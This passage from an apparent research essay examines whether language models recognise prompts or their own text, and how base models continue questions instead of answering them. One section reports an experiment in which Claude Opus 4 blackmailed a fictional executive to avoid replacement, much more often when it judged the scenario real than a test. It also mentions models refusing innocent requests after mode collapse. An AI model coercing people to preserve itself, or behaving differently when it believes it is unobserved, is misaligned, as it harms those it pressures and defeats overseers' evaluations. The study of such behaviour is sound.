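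A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely reply, or by checking what it had been about to produce. To separate the two, Lindsey repeated the experiment with 50 pairs of sentences and words. While the model processed the text before the reply, he added a pattern of activations that represents the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intentional, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding the same pattern after the reply had no similar effect, so the model was relying at least partly on a record of its earlier internal state. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and several other models showed a smaller one. The result shows that a model can make this check but not how often it does in practice, because Lindsey used only one or a few wordings for each experiment and nothing like the added activations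 occurs in training.

The check would be less useful on text from the user. A model computes a prediction for each token of a prompt, so in principle it could detect that the text keeps departing from its predictions. But this would show only that the text was improbable, which is not enough to identify it as a prompt.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried longer and less conspicuous insertions. They wrote 1,527 questions with two possible answers, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven different wordings. They inserted text arguing for the other answer into the model's reasoning, into the start of its reply, or into an earlier turn. They then asked the model, without letting it reason first, whether any of its earlier text had been inserted.

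Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text. With the most favourable way of asking, it detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning, so the low rates partly reflect how Wang and colleagues asked the question. A mismatch in style affected detection more than a mismatch in preferences, which again suggests that models notice how a text is written more readily than what it claims.

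Other results from the same work show that a detection rate can easily mislead. In transcripts of coding tasks, the testing software had added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it had not written the messages, and the rates changed substantially once the researchers removed them. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly every coding transcript, including most of the successful ones it had written. Without transcripts of the model's own work for comparison, its detection would have looked excellent.

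### What a model does after calling a scenario real

An experiment in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gives some evidence that recognising a text as artificial changes a model's output. Claude Opus 4 played an agent with access to a fictional company's email, where it read that an executive was about to replace it with another system and that he was having an affair. The researchers told the model that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and asked it to consider which before doing anything else.

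| Claude Opus 4's verdict | Share of 500 runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| Real deployment | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| No verdict | 13.8% | Not given |

Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 59 of the 107 runs in which it called the scenario real, and in 21 of the 324 in which it called it a test. Opus 4 is an older model, and these rates may not carry over to the newer models from six developers that Anthropic has since tested in further simulations.

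The difference is large, but the researchers did not control which verdict the model reached. All 500 runs began from the same instructions, so the verdicts differed because of random sampling. Once the model had written a verdict, everything it wrote afterwards was conditioned on it, much as a first word can commit a model to one explanation of a prompt. But the reasoning before the verdict could have influenced both the verdict and the behaviour that followed. If the model began by dwelling on the threat, for example, it might have been more likely both to call the scenario real and to resort to blackmail. Inserting a randomly chosen verdict would separate these effects. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its behaviour.

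Without the notice, when the scenario included a threat of replacement, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs if its goals matched the company's and 96% if they conflicted. With the notice, the rate came anywhere near these levels only in runs where the model called the scenario real. Anthropic suggests that models may assume a scenario is real unless something makes them consider the alternative. If so, even a model that can recognise constructed text may often treat it as genuine.

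## What a model predicts once it takes a text for a prompt

An economist can say what would happen if oil prices doubled tomorrow, even though they know the question is hypothetical. Similarly, a language model that takes a text for a prompt could still predict what would follow if the text were real. Whether it does depends on how its training generalises to text outside its training data.

### Two ways to continue a recognised prompt

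Hubinger and colleagues describe two generalisations. In the intended one, the model treats the prompt as a request to predict what its camera would most likely show, given the text. In the other, it predicts what the prompt's author would write next.

P versus NP is the famous open problem of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Suppose a user types: "A complete proof that P does not equal NP. Three referees have confirmed every step. Section 1: The main idea." The model correctly identifies this as text written to get a proof out of it.

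| What the model predicts | Possible output |
|---|---|
| What the camera would show | "We construct a problem in NP and show that every circuit that solves it must grow exponentially. The argument has four stages." |
| What the prompt's author would write next | "Write out the proof in full. State each lemma before you use it, and do not skip any steps." |

The first output is the one the user wanted, though it may not contain a correct proof, because the user has only conditioned the model on a document that claims to have one, and people have published many failed proofs of this result. The second output is a good prediction of a longer prompt but is useless to the user.

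Training on ordinary text doesn't favour either generalisation. In a news article, the words the journalist wrote next are also the words that come next in the training data, so both rules make the same predictions and get the same score. Their predictions differ only when the text comes from outside the training data, such as a prompt typed by a user.

The failure therefore takes two steps, and the remedies can address either one. A developer can try to keep the model from recognizing the prompt as a prompt, or try to get a model that does recognize it to predict what the camera would show anyway. Hubinger and colleagues, who divide the remedies this way, doubt the first approach will succeed, because some things are easier to check than to fake. They think the second depends largely on how the model represents its camera.

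### How the camera affects the prediction

A model with a physical camera represents its data source as one fixed, actual collection process, which in the paper's example is "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". Text that a user types today is not part of that process. Such a model may well detect that someone is querying it, but it still predicts what would have followed if the same text had appeared on those websites. This favours the intended generalisation.

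A general inductor assigns weights to many processes that might have produced its input, potentially every computable process, and updates those weights by Bayes' rule. One of these processes is a person typing into a text box. Hubinger and colleagues also mention, in a footnote, a model that learns to predict any data stream in the world that resembles its training data. Either model could treat a live prompt as part of the data it is supposed to predict, and so predict the rest of the prompt.

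The camera determines which texts count towards the prior odds in the earlier calculation. The table uses the same invented likelihoods for an ordinary and an extraordinary research report, and gives the odds that each is a prompt rather than a genuine text.

| Texts that the model counts | Prior odds | Ordinary report | Extraordinary report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data with one prompt per million genuine texts | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 10,000,000 | 1 to 10 |
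| Training data with one prompt per 10,000 genuine texts | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 100,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Live inputs, with 1,000 prompts per genuine text | 1,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 100,000,000 to 1 |

Nearly everything people type into a language model is a prompt, so if live inputs are included in the model's estimate, even an ordinary report is probably a prompt. The argument then works without an improbable text, but only if the model can distinguish live inputs from training text. A model that can't would have to rely on the prior odds from its training.

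A physical camera can also cover too short a period. If a model's camera stops in 2022, a report dated 2031 can only come from someone pretending to live later, as in Treutlein's example. The user then cannot get the model to predict actual research from 2031.

### Prompts in the training data

Even a model with the right physical camera can continue a prompt if its training data contains prompts. Hubinger and colleagues point out that such a model might faithfully predict what would appear on the internet and still assign the highest probability to the text being part of a database of prompts. In the table, raising the share of prompts in the training data from one in a million to one in 10,000 moves the odds that the extraordinary report is a prompt from 1:10 to 10:1. With the word probabilities from the earlier example, the chance that the next word is "Proof" then falls from 46% to 6%,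 and the chance that it is "Also", which starts another instruction, rises from 3% to 27%.

*A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) classifies many collections of prompts and finds that their linguistic patterns help separate prompts from general text. The test used 3,000 prompts from seven datasets and 3,000 passages from blogs, Reddit and Wikipedia. The result suggests that a model trained on such collections could learn what prompts look like. It doesn't show that any developer has trained a model on them, or how large a share of the training data they would make up.

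The layout of a collection matters as well as its size. In a bare list of prompts, a prompt is followed by more of the same prompt or by the next one, whereas in a log of chatbot conversations, a finished prompt is followed by a reply. A model that treats its input as part of a log may therefore answer the question, but it would be predicting an AI's answer rather than a human expert's, which Hubinger and colleagues consider a more serious problem than prompt continuation. So prompts in the training data make prompt continuation more likely mainly if they appear without replies, or if the user's text looks like the beginning of a longer prompt. Developers could remove prompts from the data, but this would also remove the logs with replies.

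### Which camera a model is likely to learn

Hubinger and colleagues call the intended generalisation "at least quite plausible". They think a predictive model can fairly easily understand that someone is asking it about a hypothetical text and still output what would follow if that text occurred in its training data. But they say the outcome depends mostly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and they are quite uncertain about these biases.

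Their own discussion of simplicity gives a reason for pessimism. They suspect that a model can represent its camera most simply as a general inductor, which infers the data source from the input and needs to store little about it. Representing a physical camera takes extra information, at least a distribution over the physical processes it might be. If training favours simple solutions, it may therefore favour the general inductor.

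They acknowledge that a model might not devote any capacity to tracking exotic data sources, because doing so gains it nothing in training. However, a model that runs a very general search for explanations would include them as a side effect. They worry about this mainly because such a model might conclude that its data comes from a simulation, which would let whoever runs the simulation influence its predictions. Prompt continuation is a smaller problem with the same cause.

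Small networks seem to fall somewhere between the two. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) argues that a network trained well on a mixture of sources must learn to infer its source from context. In one experiment, networks trained on tosses of many differently biased coins then predicted tosses of a fair coin, and their error depended on how many coins the training had included. Like a general inductor, these networks treat their source as unknown, but they only need to weigh the sources in their training data. This can be rigid, as in Feder and Urbanke's network, which kept applying its old hypotheses to scrambled sequences for 1,024 tokens.

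The training data of large models probably includes the idea that a live user might be writing the prompt, since the internet contains a lot of writing about people who query language models. But experiments with coins can't show whether this idea affects what the models predict.

### Looking for the camera inside the model

Hubinger and colleagues expect that only interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, can establish how models turn their picture of the world into predictions. They hope it could help ensure that a model has a physical camera, and they list how to tell such a model from a general inductor as an open problem.

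They also suggest a test that needs no access to the model's internals. Researchers could tell a model that the internet has been destroyed, or that something has corrupted its data collection, and see how its output changes. The result could be hard to interpret because, by their definition, a model with a physical camera predicts on the condition that the camera continues to exist. Its output might therefore stay the same, just as a general inductor's might.

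Recent interpretability work has made progress on a simpler problem, finding a model's beliefs about the hidden process behind a text. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used sequences from hidden Markov models, the generators in Xie and colleagues' theory. Linear probes could recover the probabilities of the generator's hidden states from a language model's activations. Early in a sequence, the probes recovered a coarser version of these probabilities, which is consistent with the language models' poorer predictions at that point.

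*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to ordinary language. The researchers steered one model's writing according to a hidden variable with eight states, then trained a second model on the resulting text. A linear readout of the second model's activations identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with access to the steered model. The second model had therefore learned to track a cause of the text that it could not observe directly.

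A belief that researchers can read from a model may not be detailed enough for the prompt argument. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), networks represented a hidden cause along a single direction in their activations. The position of the activations along that direction showed which value the evidence favoured, but not how many pieces of evidence there were. If a large model represented the prompt hypothesis this way, a probe might show that the model favoured the hypothesis, but not whether the odds were 2 to 1 or 1,000 to 1.

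None of these experiments tests which of the two generalisations a model has learned. Finding that a model believes "a user typed this" would show only that it recognises the prompt, which is compatible with both. A direct test would also have to change that belief and check whether the model switches between answering the prompt and extending it.

### When the text may be the model's own

A related problem arises when a model treats its input as its own output. This can easily happen because the input includes everything the model has generated so far. It can also happen with a user's text if the model treats itself as a likely author. Hubinger and colleagues argue that almost any continuation then counts as a good prediction. The model's prediction produces the next word, so it is right whatever the model predicts. For example, if the model gives "Proof" a probability of 90%, then "Proof"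 comes next 90% of the time. By contrast, a model that predicts a longer prompt can be wrong about what the user would have typed.

To remedy this, as with prompts, developers can try either to keep the model from recognising its own text or to get a model that predicts what would follow if the text existed on the internet, regardless of who wrote it.

*Shaking the foundations* describes a different error that also comes from feeding a model its own words. A model that happens to generate "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" may then treat this as evidence about the menu, just as the model in the earlier example treated its own "Also" as evidence of a prompt. The mistake is to treat its own words like anyone else's, so the model can make it without recognising its own writing.

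There is some evidence that fine-tuned models respond differently to their own text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's predictions on answers that it and four other models had written to the same 20 prompts. Entropy is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. Llama's entropy was clearly lowest on its own answers. The other four models also had lower entropy on their own text, so the result isn't just due to Llama's answers being easier to predict. The base version of Llama had almost the same entropy on the instruct model's answers as on the other models' answers.

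In Olmo 3, the effect was essentially absent from the base model. It appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Further training on preferences between answers extended it to text outside that turn.

One would expect low entropy from a model that predicts its own output, since such a model can be arbitrarily confident and still be right. A more ordinary explanation is that a model's own text is usually unsurprising to it, and Asvin G. and Lindsey found that unsurprising input tends to make the next prediction more confident, even in a base model. They leave open how the models distinguish their own text from other text.

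Models do much worse when researchers ask them directly. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to say which of ten models had written a text, and their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. Lindsey describes the earlier evidence as mixed, with some models above chance and others picking the answer they considered best. Poor answers to a direct question don't rule out an effect on prediction, because answering and predicting can depend on different mechanisms. When Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama whether someone else had written the start of its answer, its verdict did not depend on the internal measure of surprise that affects the entropy of its predictions.

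## How base models extend a question instead of answering it

Base models can continue a prompt instead of answering it even when the request is ordinary. A well-known example comes from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. OpenAI asked both models to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. InstructGPT wrote that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth. GPT-3 wrote four more requests, each asking for an explanation "to a 6 year old", on gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution.

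OpenAI attributes this behavior to training GPT-3 to predict the next word of internet text rather than to perform the task a user wants. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at the company, says GPT-3 is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". Axios describes the output as explanations of gravity and the other topics, but OpenAI's sample contains no explanations.

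OpenAI chose this one output to show how much better the new model was, so it doesn't establish how often GPT-3 responded this way. A larger model would not necessarily do it less, because it might simply be better at predicting a list of requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues write in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind the post, that making a model larger does not inherently make it better at following a user's intent.

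The same thing happens with translation. When GPT-3 is given "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence, its most common failure is to continue with another French sentence, according to Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021). With the wording OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3, the model sometimes wrote blanks or underscores, as if for a student to fill in the translation. Reynolds and McDonell explain that the model's distribution covers every way any person might continue the text in any plausible context, and that only some of these continuations are what the user intended.

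### Ordinary questions and improbable content

These prompts all have plausible content. Worksheets, exam papers and lists of essay topics consist of one request after another, so a model can treat the moon-landing request as genuine text and still predict more requests.

Hubinger and colleagues also claim that improbable content raises w, the model's posterior probability that a text is a prompt. Whether or not this claim is true, a model could continue most bare questions or answer most ordinary ones.

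The details of the outputs favour the ordinary explanation. GPT-3 kept the wording of the moon-landing request and changed the topic, as a list of exercises does. Someone writing a longer prompt about the moon landing would probably have stayed on that topic and added something like a request to avoid difficult words. The blanks in the translation test also look like part of a worksheet. GPT-3 dates from 2020, when the internet contained few prompts for language models, so the prior odds that a text was such a prompt should have been low. The prompt hypothesis remains possible, but the examples can be explained without it.

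### What the format of a prompt changes

Reynolds and McDonell advise users to write prompts that are consistent with the continuation they want and inconsistent with the ones they don't. Adding a line break after the French sentence makes a translation more likely. Changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English" helps further, because a second French sentence then fits less well. Quotation marks around the sentence also help, though a French passage can itself contain quotations. They consider it most reliable to use a layout in which only a translation makes sense, such as "French:" before the sentence and "English:" on the next line.

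They tested this on French-to-English translation with two versions of GPT-3. The table gives BLEU scores for the larger one, which they took to have 13 billion parameters. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Format | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original wording | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
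| Introduction of a "masterful French translator" | 32.9 | Not tested | Not tested |

The model did better with the labels and no examples than with OpenAI's wording and ten examples. The smaller model did slightly worse in the same comparison (23.5 against 25.1), but scored 26.5 with the "masterful translator" prompt. The model must already have been able to translate, since it couldn't have learned French from two labels. Reynolds and McDonell conclude that examples mainly help the model locate a task it has already learned.

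A low average score can mean bad translations or no translations, and Reynolds and McDonell did not count each kind. They suspect that failures to attempt the task explain much of the score gap between prompts with and without examples, and recommend that benchmarks report scores with and without such failures.

### Why worked examples help

A worked example is a question with its answer, placed before the question that the user wants answered. To see why it helps, suppose that 60% of the documents that contain a certain bare question are lists of questions and the other 40% answer it. If a worked example is 50 times as common in documents that answer their questions, then one example lowers the probability of a list from 60% to 3%. (These numbers are invented.)

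Worked examples should also help if the model assigns some probability to the text being a prompt. A text with three answered questions and a fourth unanswered one looks very much like a prompt, so the examples may well raise w. But if the prompt continued, an answer to the fourth question would probably come before a fifth question. The model would then write an answer under either hypothesis, although under the prompt hypothesis it would be predicting an answer written by a user. Such an answer is good enough for a question about renewable energy but not for an unsolved problem.

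An example can also make a translation worse. In the table, adding one example to the labels lowered the score from 33.3 to 27.6. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and found that the model had treated the example as part of a continuous story, so the example's content affected the translation of the next sentence.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested how far examples can replace fine-tuning. They report that base models tend to repeat the question, add questions or context, or answer in a way that people find unhelpful, but they don't say how often each happens. They then compared several ways of prompting base models on 1,000 instructions, with GPT-4 rating the helpfulness of the answers to 800 of them from 1 to 5.

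| Llama-2-7B | Helpfulness | Average words per output |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, template without examples | 3.05 | 162 |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.32 | 87 |
| Base model, examples similar to the question | 3.98 | 157 |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.22 | 200 |
| Fine-tuned chat model | 4.10 | 247 |

Lin and colleagues' own method, URIAL, adds a general description of a helpful assistant and the same three examples, with chatbot-style answers, to the prompt for every question. Together these take up 1,011 tokens. With only one of the examples, the larger Llama-2-70B scored 4.60, compared with 3.70 for the template alone and 4.50 for its fine-tuned version.

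These scores measure the quality of the output, not whether the model answered. Even without examples, the template marks where the question ends and the response begins, and Lin and colleagues say that such templates consistently get responses from base models. Much of the gain from 3.05 to 4.22 therefore probably comes from better answers. The fall from 162 to 87 words with plain examples may partly reflect less repetition, but the example answers were also short.

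Another experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests why a small addition can matter so much. They had the base version of Llama-2-7B predict each token in the fine-tuned version's answers to 1,000 questions, given the text before it. In 77.7% of positions, the base model's first choice was the token that the fine-tuned model had picked, and in 92.2% that token was among its top three. The two models differed most at the start of an answer. A base model can write a fluent answer if the software begins its output with "Thank you for asking! The".

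This fits the earlier point that the first few words commit a model to one kind of continuation. It shows less about whether a base model would have started an answer, because at every position after the first, the context already contained part of one. For example, another exam question would be an unlikely continuation after "Thank you for asking!"

Later results suggest that examples don't fully replace fine-tuning. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations that had supplied only 8% of Lin and colleagues' questions. Base models with URIAL were competitive in the first turn, but only two matched their official fine-tuned versions: Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. OpenAI's raters likewise preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, even when a prefix put GPT-3 into what OpenAI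 calls an "instruction-following mode". These comparisons also measure quality, so a base model could answer every question and still be rated lower.

### How often base models answer

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether base models answer questions, because a model must at least attempt the questions to serve as the starting point for reinforcement learning. They gave six base models 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output was in the form of an answer, right or wrong, or merely continued the text.

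They tried three formats. The first was the bare question. The second, the R1 template, describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant thinks before answering, and it ends where the assistant's thinking begins. The third, the Qwen-Math template, includes an instruction to reason step by step and uses a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark who is speaking and where each turn ends.

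| Base models | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | Answered 100% of bare questions |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B | Answered more often with the R1 template than without a template |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base (685 billion parameters) | Answered the fewest bare questions of the six, and more with the R1 template |

The largest model answered bare questions least often, and one with 1.5 billion parameters always answered them, so the tendency to continue a question does not disappear with size. It also doesn't come from a lack of ability. With a suitable template and eight attempts per problem, all six models solved some problems, including the models that often failed to answer bare questions.

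These results are the best direct evidence that format affects whether a base model answers, but they have limits. A single model judged the outputs, and a continuation could be anything from the rest of a sentence to a new problem. The questions came from a public dataset that pairs each problem with a worked solution, so a model trained on it might answer them more readily than other questions. Most importantly, all the questions were ordinary, so the results don't show how improbable content affects whether a model answers.

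### Chat data in pretraining

The result for the Qwen models is odd if they learned only from ordinary documents, because at least some of those would follow a question with another question. Liu and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the two Qwen2.5-Math models' answers.

| Prompt | 1.5B model, MATH500 | 1.5B model, average of five benchmarks | 7B model, MATH500 | 7B model, average of five benchmarks |
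|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 50.4% | 19.7% | 61.6% | 23.8% |
| R1 template | 21.2% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-Math template | 33.0% | 24.2% | 50.6% | 26.5% |
| Bare question | 61.8% | 33.1% | 69.0% | 38.2% |

Both models did best with the bare question, and worked examples made them less accurate. GPT-3 showed the opposite pattern with OpenAI's translation prompt. The 7B model scored zero with the R1 template, which evidently suited it very badly, though it may still have attempted answers, since only correct final answers count.

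The developers of Qwen2.5-Math used question-and-answer pairs from chat models during pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that the training text joined each question directly to its answer, with no template between them. If so, answers in the training data would usually follow bare questions. This would explain the 100% answering rate and the harm done by templates, but it is an inference from the models' behaviour. Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama model on joined questions and answers, which helped it gain more from reinforcement learning. They don't report whether it answered more bare questions.

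A model like this still fits the usual definition of a base model, because its developers trained it only to predict the next token. But it has had much of the training that normally turns a base model into an assistant, and Liu and colleagues describe the Qwen models as already similar to fine-tuned ones. They call DeepSeek-V3-Base "a nearly pure base model" because it answered so few bare questions. Both descriptions are based on how the models behaved, so the DeepSeek result isn't independent evidence that pure base models continue questions.

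Chat data also complicates the prompt argument because an answer follows each prompt, as in the chatbot logs discussed earlier. If the Qwen models answered an extraordinary question, they might have treated it as either a genuine question or a prompt, since both could lead to an answer. Base models with published training data would be better subjects for an experiment because researchers could count the prompts in the data and check what follows them.

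### Improbable wording

Improbable text does not always make a base model continue a prompt instead of answering it. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) found that meaningless prompts can work better than sensible ones. They tested two small base models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, on retrieving facts such as which continent an island belongs to. People wrote some of the prompts, for example "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]", where X is the island and the model has to supply Y. An algorithm constructed others by searching for the five tokens that made the correct answer most likely. One of these prompts reads "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]".

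| | OPT-350m, human prompts | OPT-350m, machine-made prompts | OPT-1.3b, human prompts | OPT-1.3b, machine-made prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.5% | 43.4% | 28.8% | 46.1% |
| Perplexity of the prompt | 600 | 40,900 | 400 | 30,300 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 600 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 600 equally likely ones. The machine-made prompts had roughly 70 times the perplexity of the human ones, yet the models gave the correct answer more often with them.

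The comparison favours the machine-made prompts, because the algorithm selected them for accuracy on this kind of task. Accuracy also varied widely between prompts, and the researchers used only relations for which at least one prompt of each type was more than 10% accurate. But even one effective machine-made prompt would show that improbable wording does not always prevent an answer.

This agrees with the posterior-odds calculation, in which a text's low probability as a document is evidence that it is a prompt only if the text is much more probable as a prompt. A string like "sequelsStationrough" is almost as unlikely in a message to a chatbot as in a document. The facts were also ordinary, since an island belonging to Antarctica is not surprising. Hubinger and colleagues consider the opposite case, a well-written text about an event that has almost certainly not happened.

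The experiment is therefore only a partial counterexample. Kervadec and colleagues scored a single completion as right or wrong and did not check whether wrong outputs continued the prompt. Models this small may also lack a useful representation of what a prompt is. Finally, the models processed meaningless strings and fluent text differently, with little overlap in the internal units each activated, so results for the strings may not carry over to fluent text.

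### A test of improbable content

Liu and colleagues varied the format and kept the questions the same. A test of the prompt argument would keep the format fixed and vary only how improbable the content is.

One could write three versions of a press release about a new drug for advanced pancreatic cancer, differing only in whether 5%, 50% or 100% of patients are free of the disease after a year. Each version would break off just before the description of the trial. One would then sample many outputs from a base model for each version and count how often it described the trial and how often it extended the prompt, for example with instructions on how to write the description. If Hubinger and colleagues are right, the model should extend the prompt more often as the percentage of disease-free patients rises.

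Format matters a great deal. The next table weights invented rates of prompt continuation by the earlier invented probabilities of a prompt, which were almost zero for ordinary content and 91% for extraordinary content. For simplicity, it assumes that format does not affect these probabilities.

| Format | Rate if the text is genuine | Rate if it is a prompt | Overall rate, ordinary content | Overall rate, extraordinary content |
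|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 60% | 70% | 60% | 69% |
| Opening of a document | 2% | 60% | 2% | 55% |
| Question after three worked examples | 1% | 3% | 1% | 3% |

The model continues bare questions so often, whatever their content, that the effect of improbable content is easy to miss. When the prompt includes worked examples, the model answers under both hypotheses, so an experiment could find almost no effect even if the model had recognised every prompt correctly. The opening of a document is the most informative format because the two hypotheses predict very different text. It is also the format Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

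A rise in prompt continuations would not be enough on its own to establish the prompt argument. Kervadec and colleagues cite earlier work showing that human-written prompts tend to work less well the higher their perplexity. An improbable press release might therefore get worse outputs simply because the model predicts it badly. To control for this, the experimenters could add a version with a 5% cure rate, worded unusually enough to match the perplexity of the 100% version. If the prompt argument is right, the extraordinary result should produce more prompt continuations than the unusual wording.

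The outputs would also need more than two categories. A model might respond to the improbable 100% cure rate by turning the press release into a short story, a parody or a report of fraud. These outputs would show that the model had detected the improbability, but they would count against the claim that it infers a user wrote the text. Whoever sorts the outputs should not know which version produced them.

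The experimenters should sample at a temperature of 1, so that outputs occur as often as the model's probabilities imply. At temperature zero, the chance of a continuation could rise from 5% to 40% without changing any output. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% at the usual significance level, they would need about 435 independent outputs for each version. These should come from many different press releases, because repeated outputs from one text could reflect a quirk of that text. The experiment would cost little money to run with any openly available base model.

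None of the studies described here included such a test. Reynolds and McDonell, Lin and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all used ordinary tasks, and Kervadec and colleagues varied the wording but not how surprising the facts were. Their results show that base models can continue a prompt instead of answering it and that the format strongly affects whether they do. The claim that improbable content has an effect of its own is still supported only by the theoretical argument.

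## What fine-tuning changes, and why the failure can remain

If a base model extends a question instead of answering it, developers can train it further until an answer is the more likely continuation. This works well for everyday questions, and users of commercial chatbots rarely see the problem. Whether it works for the improbable texts in Hubinger and colleagues' argument is less clear. If training only multiplies the odds of an answer by some factor, the fine-tuned model can still fail to answer when those odds were low enough in the base model.

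### Reinforcement learning as a change to the odds

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then adjust the language model so that its outputs score well. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a high score can't be the only goal. The best strategy would then be to produce the single highest-scoring text every time, even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, and maximise

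E[r] − β × KL(π′, π).

Here π is the base model's distribution, π′ is the distribution of the model in training, and E[r] is the average reward of its outputs. The KL divergence, KL(π′, π), measures how far π′ has moved from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

Korbak and colleagues show which distribution does best on this objective. They write the result for whole texts. For an output y that follows a fixed prompt x, it becomes

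π′(y | x) = π(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where r(x, y) is the reward for that output and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates, is short. Some algebra turns the objective into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π′ and the distribution on the right-hand side. The model can't change β log Z, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are identical.

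This is Bayes' rule again. The base model is the prior, and the factor exp(r/β) acts like evidence for outputs that score well.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every answer scores 2 points more than every prompt continuation, and that β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(2/0.5), or about 55. If the base model answers a prompt 30% of the time, the trained model answers it 96% of the time. But if the base model answers only 1% of the time, the trained model answers only 36% of the time.

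| Reward advantage of answering | β | Odds multiplied by | 30% becomes | 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 55 | 96% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2,981 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 76% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 54% | 3% |

Because the factor is the same for both prompts, the odds of an answer to the first remain 42 times those for the second after training. In the earlier invented example, a base model extended the opening of a document 2% of the time if the content was ordinary and 55% if it was extraordinary. Multiplying the odds of an answer by 55 reduces these rates to about 1 in 2,700 and 1 in 46. The failure becomes much rarer, but a larger share of the remaining failures involves extraordinary texts.

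A smaller β would nearly eliminate the failure, as the second row of the table shows, but it would also bring the model closer to repeating its highest-scoring output. Hubinger and colleagues want a penalty both for this reason and because many rewards only make sense up to a point. They also suggest bounded rewards, which limit how far training can move the model and therefore how much it can reduce the failure. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.5, training can multiply the odds of an answer by at most 7.4, so a 1% chance can rise to only about 7%.

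### When the calculation holds

The formula describes the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that the model produces. If the model answers a prompt 1% of the time and the software samples eight outputs, there is a 92% chance that none of them is an answer, in which case the model learns nothing about answering from that prompt. Failures are therefore hardest to correct directly on prompts that the base model almost never answers.

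The calculation also assumes that the reward advantage carries over to unusual prompts. Developers mostly train on the kinds of request they expect from customers, not on forged records of decades of research. After training, the model receives no reward and relies on the habits it learned. The formula can't be used to predict how those habits generalise to a text unlike any in training. If the effective advantage on such a text fell from 2 points to 0.5, the chance of an answer in the second example would be 3%. But a model that had learned a general habit of answering whatever appears in the user's turn might answer the improbable text as reliably as any other.

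Real training also departs from the objective in other ways. Hubinger and colleagues cite a finding by Gao and colleagues that an explicit KL penalty brought no more true reward than stopping training early at the same distance from the base model. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that the formal result holds for early stopping, though they think the practical difference may be small. They also discuss mode collapse, in which a model settles on one high-scoring way of responding and neglects others that are just as good. For instance, a model trained to avoid harm may refuse innocent requests. A model at the optimum of Korbak and colleagues' objective would keep the alternatives. Mode collapse probably helps prevent prompt continuation, since a model that has collapsed onto answering leaves even less probability for anything else.

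Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary. It doesn't explain, for example, why reward in experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula is more useful for showing why a low base probability might persist after training than for predicting how often an actual product will fail.

### What supervised fine-tuning trains

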